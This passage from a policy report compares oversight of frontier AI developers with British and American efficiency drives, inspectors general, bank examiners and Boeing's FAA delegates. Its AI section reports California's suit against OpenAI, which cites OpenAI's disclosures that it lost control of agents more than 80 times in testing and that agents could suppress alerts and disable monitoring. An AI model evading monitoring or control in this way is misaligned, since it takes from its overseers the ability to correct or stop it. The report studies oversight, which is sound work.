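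The Accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The head of an audit firm calls this sort of arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

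In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to have advanced models tested through the Department of Energy, and fining them at least $1 million a day if they released a model without complying. Another bill, the VET AI Act, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Neither appears to have become law by November 2026. The administration prefers what President Trump calls "self-policing". In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. A federal task force that he announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

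### Enforcement without an audit law

Authorities can also use general business law against a developer. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The commission enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could compare a company's public promises about safety with its internal records, even without an audit law or an invitation from the company.

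On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

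OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked extensively and transparently to address the problem since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and court orders. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though the state may well argue for a higher count. A court order could matter much more, because it might require particular safeguards or regular outside checks that OpenAI could not renegotiate as it can an agreement with METR.

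Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents have not been separately confirmed as attacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI's published finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

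This could discourage the candour that an internal audit needs. A plaintiff would likely demand a list of exceptions like the one in the illustration, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to create it. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of making misleading claims about safety, and a board that fears such an accusation has a good reason to let auditors check those claims before the company publishes them. How developers respond will probably depend on whether courts and regulators go easier on a company that found a problem itself, reported it and fixed it.

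## Efficiency and evaluation drives in British and American government

The British and American governments have repeatedly tried to make their departments find and fix bad management. Auditors and academics have checked several of these efforts, so there is better evidence about their results than there is for any AI company.

### The Rayner scrutinies

Within days of becoming Britain's Prime Minister in May 1979, Margaret Thatcher brought in Derek Rayner, joint managing director of the retailer Marks and Spencer, to cut waste in central government. He worked one day a week without pay and led a small office called the Efficiency Unit. *Reforming the Civil Service* (Haddon, 2012), a history for the think tank Institute for Government, explains that Rayner thought a large office would only duplicate the Treasury and the existing auditors. His few staff couldn't examine much themselves, so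 departments' own officials carried out short studies called scrutinies.

A department chose one activity, such as paying social security benefits or buying ordinary supplies for the armed forces, and assigned a few officials to study it. These officials were often fairly junior, and knew the department but did not necessarily work in the area they studied. They questioned parts of the work that people normally took for granted, and reported to their minister and the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. Rayner expected departments to begin making the agreed changes within 12 months of the start of a scrutiny, according to his guidance, which went to ministers' offices with the Cabinet Office's *Efficiency and Waste in Central Government* (1979). The studies were cheap. The one on benefit payments cost £23,000, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament.

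The officials who carried out the scrutinies knew things that Rayner could not easily have learned, and they had unusual freedom to report them. Ian Beesley, who carried out a scrutiny and later ran the Efficiency Unit, remembered that his report went to the minister under his own name and that nobody could change it. But departments chose the topics, and one permanent secretary eventually wanted a scrutiny of why the canteen food was so disappointing.

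Rayner also needed Thatcher's support, and at first she was doubtful. She wrote on one of his notes that the plan resembled an earlier spending review that "got nowhere and took up top people's time". Still, she told her cabinet that she fully supported the programme. She later held seminars at which ministers and permanent secretaries had to present their results to her in person, and some of them asked the Efficiency Unit for help. Rayner said that the Prime Minister could remove an obstacle just by expressing interest.

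The first round was not a success, despite Thatcher's support and the officials' knowledge. Departments had devised their own methods, the expected savings shrank on closer inspection, and changes came late. Rayner then gave departments a template, with teams of two to five people and a limit of 90 days. Thatcher also became keener after seeing the first results, so it is hard to know how much of any later improvement was due to the template.

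### Savings found and savings made

In April 1983 a minister told Parliament that 139 scrutinies and wider reviews had identified possible savings and extra income of £400 million a year. Hansard (1983) records that departments had taken firm decisions worth £180 million a year. Neither figure measures what departments had actually saved.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits departments for Parliament and is independent of the government, examined the scrutinies in *The Rayner Scrutiny Programmes, 1979 to 1983* (1986). A Cabinet Office minute listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2014) describes the aim as giving Parliament "an independent account" of what the scrutinies had contributed. According to Haddon's summary of the NAO report, officials had completed 155 scrutinies by the time Rayner left in 1983 and had identified potential savings of £421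 million a year. The NAO followed up a fifth of the scrutinies and concluded that departments had so far achieved £171 million of these savings, or 41%. Another £100 million might follow when departments had carried out everything they had accepted, which would bring the share to 64%.

Accounts of this audit conflict. Haddon also writes that only half of the savings proved acceptable and attainable, which doesn't fit those totals. Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back* gives much lower figures, with £51 million delivered out of £215 million identified. These figures may cover only the scrutinies that the auditors followed up. On either set of figures, departments had delivered less than half of the savings their own officials had identified.

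The Efficiency Unit had already published a review, *Making Things Happen*, in October 1985. Thatcher told Parliament that the review put the savings at £750 million, with more to come, but also found that departments were slow to decide on recommendations and that the delays cost money (Hansard). She later gave a total of more than £900 million (Hansard, *Management and efficiency*), and a minister claimed £1.3 billion (Hansard, 1990). These totals look far better than the NAO's estimate, mainly because they measure something different.

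| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 1983 | £180 million a year | Savings and income that departments had firmly decided on |
| October 1985 | £750 million | Total saved since 1979, by the Efficiency Unit's count |
| February 1986 | £295 million a year, and over £900 million in total | Savings the government said it had achieved from about 290 scrutinies and reviews |
| March 1986 | £171 million a year | Savings achieved from the scrutinies of 1979–1983, by the NAO's estimate |
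| June 1990 | £1.3 billion | Total savings that departments had agreed to since 1979 |

Even the £171 million may overstate what the scrutinies saved. The NAO found that many of the savings were in areas where budgets were already tight, or were savings that departments had already planned. Thatcher was also cutting the civil service, which by early 1986 was 18% smaller than in 1979. Departments might therefore have made some of these savings without the scrutinies, but the NAO could not say how many. It did think the scrutinies had made senior managers in some departments more aware of what they could improve.

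The best evidence about sponsors comes from the Efficiency Unit's review. The same Prime Minister backed all the scrutinies, but not all of them led to action. Action usually followed when the permanent secretary took charge, but the department was less likely to carry out the changes fully when the permanent secretary delegated the matter, however much political attention the scrutiny had received. A scrutiny evidently needed a sponsor inside the department as well as one in Downing Street. However, the Unit was judging its own programme, and permanent secretaries may have preferred to take charge of the scrutinies that were easiest to carry out.

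Thatcher accepted the review's recommendations and made permanent secretaries responsible for results, but this does not seem to have solved the problem quickly. In May 1985 her office had told ministers that implementation "often lacks the same sense of urgency as the scrutiny itself", according to a letter listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government Machinery* (2014). In June 1986 she was still writing "we must do better on implementation" on a report about the scrutinies of 1983, according to another of the foundation's file lists (2014).

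### Next Steps

By 1986 departments had got used to scrutinies, and the Efficiency Unit was worried about its future. *The Civil Service Reforms of the 1980s* (Kandiah and Lowe, 2007) contains the transcript of a seminar at which former officials looked back on the period. Robin Ibbs, who had succeeded Rayner, said that the savings "did not amount to a row of beans" compared with total government spending. Richard Wilson, a senior official at the time, recalled that the Unit feared permanent secretaries would use the months before an election to sideline it. He said that Kate Jenkins, the Unit's head, thought it needed a project.

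Jenkins proposed a scrutiny of what was holding back better management across the civil service. She and two colleagues, Karen Caines and Andrew Jackson, followed the usual method and finished in March 1987, after 90 working days and at a cost of £50,000. They interviewed more than 150 people, including 21 ministers and 26 permanent secretaries. Jenkins thought some of the most senior officials helped because they didn't expect anything important to come of it. Outside London, the team met officials who had heard about job cuts but knew little of the management reforms of the previous seven years. Rayner had hoped good examples would spread through the service, but apparently they had not spread far.

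The team concluded that a uniform organisation could not suit all government services. It recommended moving most of them into agencies, each with its own budget and a written agreement on what it had to achieve. The Treasury feared losing control of spending, and its minister, Nigel Lawson, objected that the head of an agency would effectively answer to nobody. In November 1987 Thatcher backed the Treasury's objections. The two sides negotiated a compromise, and *Improving Management in Government: The Next Steps* came out in February 1988, almost a year after the team had finished it.

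Earlier reforms had faded once ministers stopped paying attention, so the team wanted someone powerful to be responsible for this one. The job went to Peter Kemp, who had argued the Treasury's case against the reform. The first agency, for vehicle inspection, opened in August 1988. Half of all civil servants worked in agencies within seven years, and about three-quarters did after a decade. The team had originally aimed for 95% in five years, but Kandiah and Lowe judge the change much faster than any other major civil service reform.

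Next Steps continued after Thatcher left office in November 1990. Robin Butler, the Cabinet Secretary, persuaded her successor, John Major, that it fitted his plans for more open and accountable public services. Butler also briefed the Labour opposition before the elections of 1992 and 1997. A summary of the Institute for Government's *Civil Service Reform in the Real World* (2014) treats these briefings as important, because new ministers often see no reason to support a reform they associate with their predecessors. The agencies probably also helped the reform last, because moving thousands of officials back into their old departments would be expensive and would need its own sponsor, whereas a Prime Minister can easily drop a series of short studies.

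### Checking the Gershon savings

In July 2004 Tony Blair's government accepted the recommendations of a review by Sir Peter Gershon and set much larger targets than Rayner had. By March 2008 departments were to make efficiency gains of £21.5 billion a year and cut 70,600 posts. The Office of Government Commerce, part of the Treasury, coordinated the programme. Departments could keep the money they saved and spend it on other services, so most of the savings would not show up as smaller budgets. They could also count better services, or more services, as gains. Of the 200 projects that reported gains, 80 had started before Gershon published his review.

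The National Audit Office's first check, *Progress in improving government efficiency* (2006), found that the £4.7 billion of efficiency gains reported by then should not be regarded as final. Its second, *The Efficiency Programme* (2007), examined 25 projects to test the reliability of the £13.3 billion that departments had reported by September 2006. The auditors took the five largest projects, worth £4.1 billion, and chose another 20 at random to represent the remaining £9.2 billion. They asked whether each gain was measured from a fair starting point and took account of costs, whether it would last, and whether it left the quality of the service intact.

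The auditors rated £3.5 billion of the £13.3 billion, or 26%, as reliable. The share rises to 77% with gains that they considered real but uncertain in size. The National Audit Office's *Progress with VFM savings and lessons for cost reduction programmes* (2010) applied similar ratings to part of the programme that followed Gershon's.

| The NAO's judgement | Gershon gains reported by September 2006 | Successor programme, savings checked by July 2010 |
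|---|---|---|
| Fair account of the savings | £3.5 billion (26%) | 38% |
| Savings, but with some uncertainty | £6.7 billion (51%) | 44% |
| Not shown to be savings, or possibly well wide of the mark | £3.1 billion (23%) | 18% |
| Amount covered | £13.3 billion, estimated from 25 projects | £2.8 billion, in five departments |

The percentages for Gershon are rough because they rely on 20 projects to represent more than two-thirds of the money. The NAO also applied stricter rules than the government had set, so a department could follow its instructions and still get a poor rating. For example, Gershon let departments report savings without subtracting the continuing costs of achieving them, but the NAO wanted those costs subtracted.

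Some of the figures were weak. One department spent £1 million on communication equipment for fire brigades against a budget of £9 million and reported a gain of £8 million, but it could not show that the budget had been realistic. The Department of Health claimed £518 million from patients spending less time in hospital, but it had adjusted the starting figure in a way the auditors considered statistically unsound. The unadjusted data gave £209 million. The department also claimed £93 million for reducing family doctors' paperwork, and for many of the changes it assumed that half of the doctors would comply. The Ministry of Defence counted savings from retiring fighter jets early, although it had already planned to retire them within a few years.

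Other figures were much harder to inflate. The auditors gave substantial assurance on job cuts after checking two large departments, because both had sound staff records and defined a post consistently. Police forces had little reason to exaggerate their cash savings, even without an outside auditor, because the amounts came out of their budgets at the start of the year and a force that claimed too much would run short.

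In one large programme, the Ministry of Defence also had its internal auditors test a sample of the claimed savings each year. It used the share they considered reliable to calculate the savings it reported for the whole programme. The NAO recommended this arrangement to other departments. It resembles the internal audit function that Schuett wants at frontier developers, except that the ministry's published figure depended directly on the auditors' findings.

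Independent checking visibly changed how departments measured their gains. At the end of 2005, 108 projects had no starting figure to measure gains against. After the NAO's first report, the Office of Government Commerce issued new guidance based on its recommendations, and by the second report every project had a starting figure. But three years later the auditors were again finding unsuitable starting figures and poor data. The published checks show how far to believe the claims, but not whether departments saved more money because they expected an audit.

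Public Finance's *Efficiency gains still not backed by facts* (2007) reported that Edward Leigh, then chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, told people not to "bet your house" on the £13.3 billion. Despite the auditors' doubts, the government declared success in November 2008, announcing final gains of £26.5 billion, £5 billion above the target. About half of the £26.5 billion had been added since the NAO's second check. The problem has continued under later governments. Civil Service World's *NAO flags ‘weaknesses’ in £7.8bn Cabinet Office savings figures* describes gaps in the evidence for more recent claims, and no requirement to say whether a saving in one part of government had created costs in another.

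### Rating American programmes

The administration of George W. Bush tried to judge results as well as savings. In 2002 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire of about 25 to 30 questions on a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Results counted for half the score. Agencies supplied answers and evidence, and OMB's budget examiners decided the scores. A programme without acceptable measures or data was rated "results not demonstrated", however well it had done on the other questions. About half of the 234 programmes in the first round received this rating. OMB had rated about a thousand programmes by 2008.

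The examiners were independent of the agencies they rated, but they worked for the president, whose budget the ratings were supposed to inform. In *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (2006), John Gilmour and David Lewis tested whether the scores affected the president's budget proposals for 2004. Programmes with higher scores tended to get better proposals, but only in departments traditionally associated with the Democrats. One explanation is that a Republican administration wanted evidence before supporting programmes it was inclined to doubt, and supported its favourites whatever their scores. In a second paper, they found an effect for small and medium-sized programmes but not for large ones.

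These were also only proposals. Congress sets the actual budgets, and its members mostly paid little attention to the ratings.

PART might still have been worthwhile if it had helped managers run their programmes. Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu examined this in *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), using large government surveys of federal managers. Managers involved in PART were more likely to say they used performance data to refine their measures and goals, but not clearly more likely to say they used it to solve problems or decide where to put staff and money. Managers reported using data for these last two purposes more often when their leaders were committed to results, when they regularly discussed the data with colleagues, and when they had enough authority to act on it.

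This again suggests that a sponsor close to the work matters more than one in the White House. But the surveys are self-reported, and a manager who likes using data may also think better of a boss who asks for it. The researchers also could not randomly assign good or bad leaders to agencies.

Barack Obama's new administration stopped the PART ratings in 2009. Earlier attempts to write the system into law had failed.

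### Evaluation officers and learning agendas

Congress gave evaluation a firmer legal basis with the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which President Trump signed in January 2019. The act requires each of the 24 largest federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer based on expertise and without regard to politics. Each agency must also publish an evaluation plan every year and a learning agenda every four years. A learning agenda lists the questions an agency needs to answer to do its work better, such as whether a training scheme helps people find jobs. It also lists the data and methods the agency will use to answer them.

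The Act protects the office of evaluator better than the evaluations themselves. It provided no dedicated money for evaluations, and many agencies gave the new title to someone who already had another job. It also doesn't require an agency to change anything when an evaluation shows that a programme has failed.

Evidence on use is mixed. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed federal managers, who reported using performance information more than in earlier surveys. But most agencies did not publish their first full learning agendas until 2022, so these can't explain the increase. Evaluation officers had only recently started, and agencies had also been building up their use of data under an older law.

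In February 2025, the Trump administration cancelled contracts worth about $900 million at the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, and the following month it dismissed most of the institute's staff. That year it also closed the US Agency for International Development, which had run one of the government's larger evaluation programmes. The Act remained in force and required a second set of learning agendas in early 2026. But an agency can publish a list of questions after losing the people who would have answered them, which fits Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling.

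### The Department of Government Efficiency

Many of those cuts involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created on his first day back in office in January 2025, with Elon Musk as its public leader. Trump was at least as powerful a sponsor as Rayner's. DOGE published a "wall of receipts" listing cancelled contracts, grants and leases, and a running total of its savings.

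Reporters soon found errors, including a contract worth $8 million that DOGE had listed at $8 billion. More generally, DOGE often counted the most that the government could have spent under a contract. Agencies frequently spend much less than this maximum, so cancelling the contract saves less too. Politico reported in August 2025 that, of the $32.7 billion in claimed contract savings it could check, about $1.4 billion, or 4%, was real. That percentage can't be applied to grants or job cuts. DOGE deserves some credit for publishing a list that outsiders could check, but they were checking it after the totals had made the news. Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the agencies' own watchdogs, in his first week.

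In November 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before its mandate was due to end.

DOGE relied heavily on newcomers to government, many of them from technology companies, whereas Rayner used officials who already knew the department. Insiders' knowledge may not explain the difference in the quality of the figures, because the insiders who reported the Gershon gains also produced many unreliable numbers, and DOGE was trying to cut far more money, far more quickly, than Rayner. Nobody has given the same activity to a team of insiders and a team of outsiders, with the same sponsor and auditor, and compared their savings.

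## Inspectors inside agencies, banks and Boeing

Rayner's scrutinies each lasted a few months, and DOGE existed as a central body for about ten months. Other American inspectors work inside an organisation permanently. Inspectors general audit government departments from within, bank examiners work on site at the largest banks, and around 1,500 Boeing employees approved parts of their own company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). All of them could see much more than an outsider, yet serious problems went uncorrected in all three cases.

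| | Inspectors general | Resident bank examiners | Boeing's representatives before the 2020 reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The agency they check | A Federal Reserve Bank or another regulator | Boeing |
| Who can remove them | The President or, at many smaller bodies, the agency's head | The regulator | Boeing, as their employer; the FAA could also withdraw their authority |
| What they can do about a problem | Recommend a change and report to Congress | Have the regulator demand a repair, lower the bank's rating or issue a binding order | Refuse approval or raise the matter inside Boeing |
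| Who hears about it | The agency, Congress and usually the public | The bank and the regulator; the public only if there is a formal order | Boeing, and the FAA if somebody passes it on |

### Inspectors general

After fraud scandals in several departments, Congress passed the Inspector General Act of 1978, which created the modern office of inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* counts inspectors general in 70 federal bodies. Each leads a staff of auditors and investigators who look for waste, fraud and mismanagement and recommend improvements. Together the offices employ about 14,000 people.

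In the larger departments, the President appoints the inspector general with Senate confirmation. Under the Act, the President must choose on ability and without regard to politics. The heads of many smaller agencies appoint their own inspectors general. An inspector general works under the agency head's general supervision, but the head usually can't stop an audit. There are exceptions at a few agencies with sensitive work. For example, the director of the CIA can halt an investigation but must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons within seven days (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Inspectors general in the larger departments also have a separate account in the federal budget, which prevents a secretary from moving their money elsewhere.

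The law entitles inspectors general to their agency's records, but from 2010 the FBI withheld some wiretap, grand jury and other records from the Justice Department's inspector general until the department's leaders approved their release. The department's lawyers backed the FBI in 2015, and the inspector general's right to the records remained unclear until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

Twice a year, each inspector general reports to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within 30 days. The head can attach comments but can't change the text. If the inspector general reports a serious or flagrant problem, the deadline is seven days. Congress can therefore learn about a problem that the agency would rather keep quiet. An internal auditor at a frontier developer could normally report such a problem only to the board.

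An inspector general can recommend changes but can't order an agency to make them. If the agency refuses, Congress can hold a hearing, cut its budget or change the law. This limit keeps inspectors from having to audit their own decisions, but it also lets an agency go years without acting on a correct finding.

The FAA received two such findings about the system Boeing used. In November 2011 the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers to oversee the manufacturers' employees who approved aircraft on its behalf. In October 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff this oversight needed, and that its checks often found paperwork errors instead of safety problems. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's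 *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Congress ordered the agency in 2018 to set up an office to improve the system. The office opened in March 2019, the month of the aircraft's second fatal crash.

As with the efficiency drives, most of the savings that inspectors general report are ones they have identified but agencies may not have made. MeriTalk's *CIGIE Report IGs Saved Over $71 Billion in FY24* puts the total for the 2024 fiscal year at $71.1 billion, with $52.7 billion from audit recommendations and $18.4 billion from investigations. The *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for 2025 from CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, more cautiously describes its total of $65.6 billion as "potential savings", or roughly $17 for every dollar spent on the offices. The money from investigations is more certain, although it includes sums that people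 owe the government and may never pay.

### The dismissals of January 2025

Senator Thomas Eagleton told the Senate in 1978 that independence was the most important characteristic of an inspector general, but the Inspector General Act let the President remove one for any reason, as long as he gave Congress his reasons. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2023) notes that since 2008 the President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice, and that a later law requires a "substantive rationale". The Postal Service's inspector general has much stronger protection and can be removed only for cause, with the agreement of seven of the nine postal governors.

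On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. (The number is 19 in a document critical of DOGE from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.) AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that they received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and that Trump dismissed the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers, networks and buildings. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" (Government Executive, 2025) but gave no reason specific to any one of them.

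Eight of the 17 sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate them, although she wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious" (quoted by CBS News). If she put them back, Trump could send Congress the notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, and she didn't think losing those 30 days was the irreparable harm needed to justify an order.

The judge put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because that case could expand the President's power to remove officials. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the inspectors general's case resumed in July 2026, when the judge told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. She had not ruled on back pay by late July. Within about four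 months of the dismissals, Trump had nominated successors for four of the eight inspectors general, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Department of Labor.

The notice rule was supposed to give Congress time to object to a removal. It depended on the President obeying it, or on a court being able to undo the removal if he didn't. A Congressional Research Service paper quotes the Supreme Court's remark that removal is "a powerful tool for control", because an official will obey whoever can use it. An inspector general now considering an embarrassing audit knows that the Act's procedure did little to protect earlier inspectors general.

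The offices kept working without their leaders. They issued nearly 2,000 audit and inspection reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The astounding accomplishments of the Inspector General community in 2025*, and the potential savings they identified were only about 8% below the previous year's. We can't tell from these totals whether the dismissals did any damage, because many of the audits must have begun before January and nobody can count the investigations that acting inspectors general decided not to open.

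### Resident bank examiners

Bank examiners are better protected from the organisations they check. A Federal Reserve Bank or another regulator hires and pays them, and the bank they examine can complain to their superiors but can't remove them.

Examiners visit a small bank every year or so. At the largest banks, a team works all year, often in offices on the premises. They read the same reports as managers, meet the bank's risk and audit staff, and examine particular businesses, such as a trading desk, in detail. When they find a weakness, the regulator can send the bank's board and executives a "matter requiring attention" with a deadline. The bank proposes a fix, and examiners check it before closing the matter. If the bank is slow or the problem is serious, the regulator can lower its confidential rating, which may prevent it from buying other banks, or issue a binding public order with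 fines. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, although Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams, with staff who rotate.

The New York Fed, which supervises several of the largest American banks, had examiners inside them before the 2008 financial crisis. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, later told senators that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had asked him in late spring 2009 to study what had gone wrong (Beim, 2014). New York Fed staff told Beim that colleagues often saw problems but hesitated to act on them, and he concluded that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference".

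Examiners depended on the bank's managers for information, and many thought a "non-confrontational style" would keep it coming, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Some were also too junior or poorly trained to press a senior banker. Despite their legal authority, examiners also needed a sponsor. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes a passage on how much they needed their own managers' support when a bank complained, and how demoralising it was to go without it.

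One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior Fed officers asked Beim to remove the remark and that he refused. The New York Fed deserves some credit for ordering a study of its own failings. But CU Times' headline is too strong, because interviews about an institution's culture can't establish whether bolder examiners would have prevented the crisis.

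Two years after Beim's report, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change this finding and fired her because she refused, while the New York Fed said the reason was her performance. In 2014, reporters published parts of the 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded, including examiners discussing how gently to raise a doubtful transaction with Goldman. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right, partly because the supervisory guidance she relied on was not the kind of law or regulation the whistleblower statute covered. Goldman had no power to fire Segarra, but her independence from the bank gave her little protection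 from her own employer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2011 a Federal Reserve official told a Senate subcommittee that better rules would help only if supervisors found risks early and banks fixed them promptly. The record of a later Senate hearing on regulatory capture quotes this statement as a standard the New York Fed was failing to meet. The San Francisco Fed also failed to meet it when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023.

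The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

A dedicated Federal Reserve team had been supervising Silicon Valley Bank for two years when it failed. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had told the bank in November 2021 that its plans for a sudden loss of deposits were weak, yet they continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate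 risk in several examinations, but issued no formal finding on this until late 2022. In August 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its management, and they were still working on it when the bank failed seven months later.

The examiners had access, technical knowledge and legal power, and they had documented many of the problems. But there was no point at which an unresolved finding automatically became an order. At each step, someone had to decide that the evidence was strong enough to escalate, while the bank was still profitable and its executives could promise to do better.

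Barr attributed some of the delay to a change in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Quarles rejected this explanation, and Barr was hardly a neutral judge of him. But the Government Accountability Office, which had no part in supervising the bank, also concluded in 2023 that regulators had identified the problems but had been too slow to escalate them.

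In November 2025 the Fed published instructions for examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on banks' procedures and documents. This might help them find a problem like the bonds sooner, but it might also make it harder to act on poor management before the losses appear.

### What extra attention does to a bank

Judging bank supervision only by its failures would be unfair, since failures like Silicon Valley Bank get reviewed but nobody investigates a bank that stayed sound because an examiner insisted that it fix a problem. Simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would also be unfair, because supervisors spend the most time on banks that are large, complicated or already in trouble.

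*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors' time records show that they spend more hours on the largest banks in each one, even after allowing for the banks' size, complexity and risk. A bank that would be among the largest in one district might not be in New York, so the researchers could match top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in another district.

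The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when their industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. In a summary of an earlier version, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) add that these banks' shares were less risky but had correspondingly lower returns, so shareholders may have given up some return for the extra safety.

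Being the biggest bank in a region could also make managers more cautious for other reasons, such as local prominence. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed and were studying the value of their employer's work. Other researchers have studied the same question using other incidental differences in supervision, such as a bank's distance from its supervisor's office. Delis and others found that banks reduced their risks after public enforcement orders, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog.

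Hirtle and colleagues measured how many hours examiners spent on a bank, not whether they worked inside the bank, so their result doesn't show that placing examiners there helps. Those examiners could also escalate to binding orders, so an evaluator who can only publish a report might have a smaller effect. No comparable study of AI developers exists.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

No airline can fly a new design until the FAA has certified it. For more than 50 years the agency has let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work, and regulators in other countries do the same. The employees know the design better than any visiting official, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to examine everything itself. Its acting administrator said in May 2019 that American airlines had carried seven billion passengers in ten years with one death.

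Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which let it authorise a whole company. Boeing could then appoint and manage its own representatives, with little FAA involvement in the choice. A Boeing engineer would test and analyse a component, and a Boeing representative would decide for the FAA whether it met the rules. The FAA was supposed to review the novel and safety-critical items itself, check a selection of the representatives' work, and issue the certificate.

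According to a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing paid the representatives and its managers supervised them. Managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. An FAA office of 42 to 45 people, only 23 or 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 representatives. Some of the engineers were new and had little experience of certification. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

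In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

That same month, Boeing surveyed its representatives. More than 520 replied, and 39% said they had encountered undue pressure. Of those, 80% had encountered it more than once. The representatives mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both a Boeing expert and the FAA's agent. Of all respondents, 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

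The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. Its report sometimes says that these people "experienced" undue pressure and sometimes that they "perceived potential" undue pressure, a weaker claim. About two-thirds of the representatives also didn't reply, and those who did may not have been typical. But Boeing had asked the question itself and had good reason to worry about the answer. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, emphasised to Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but that knowledge would help little if nearly a third feared the consequences of using it. In June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020).

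### What the representatives knew about the 737 MAX

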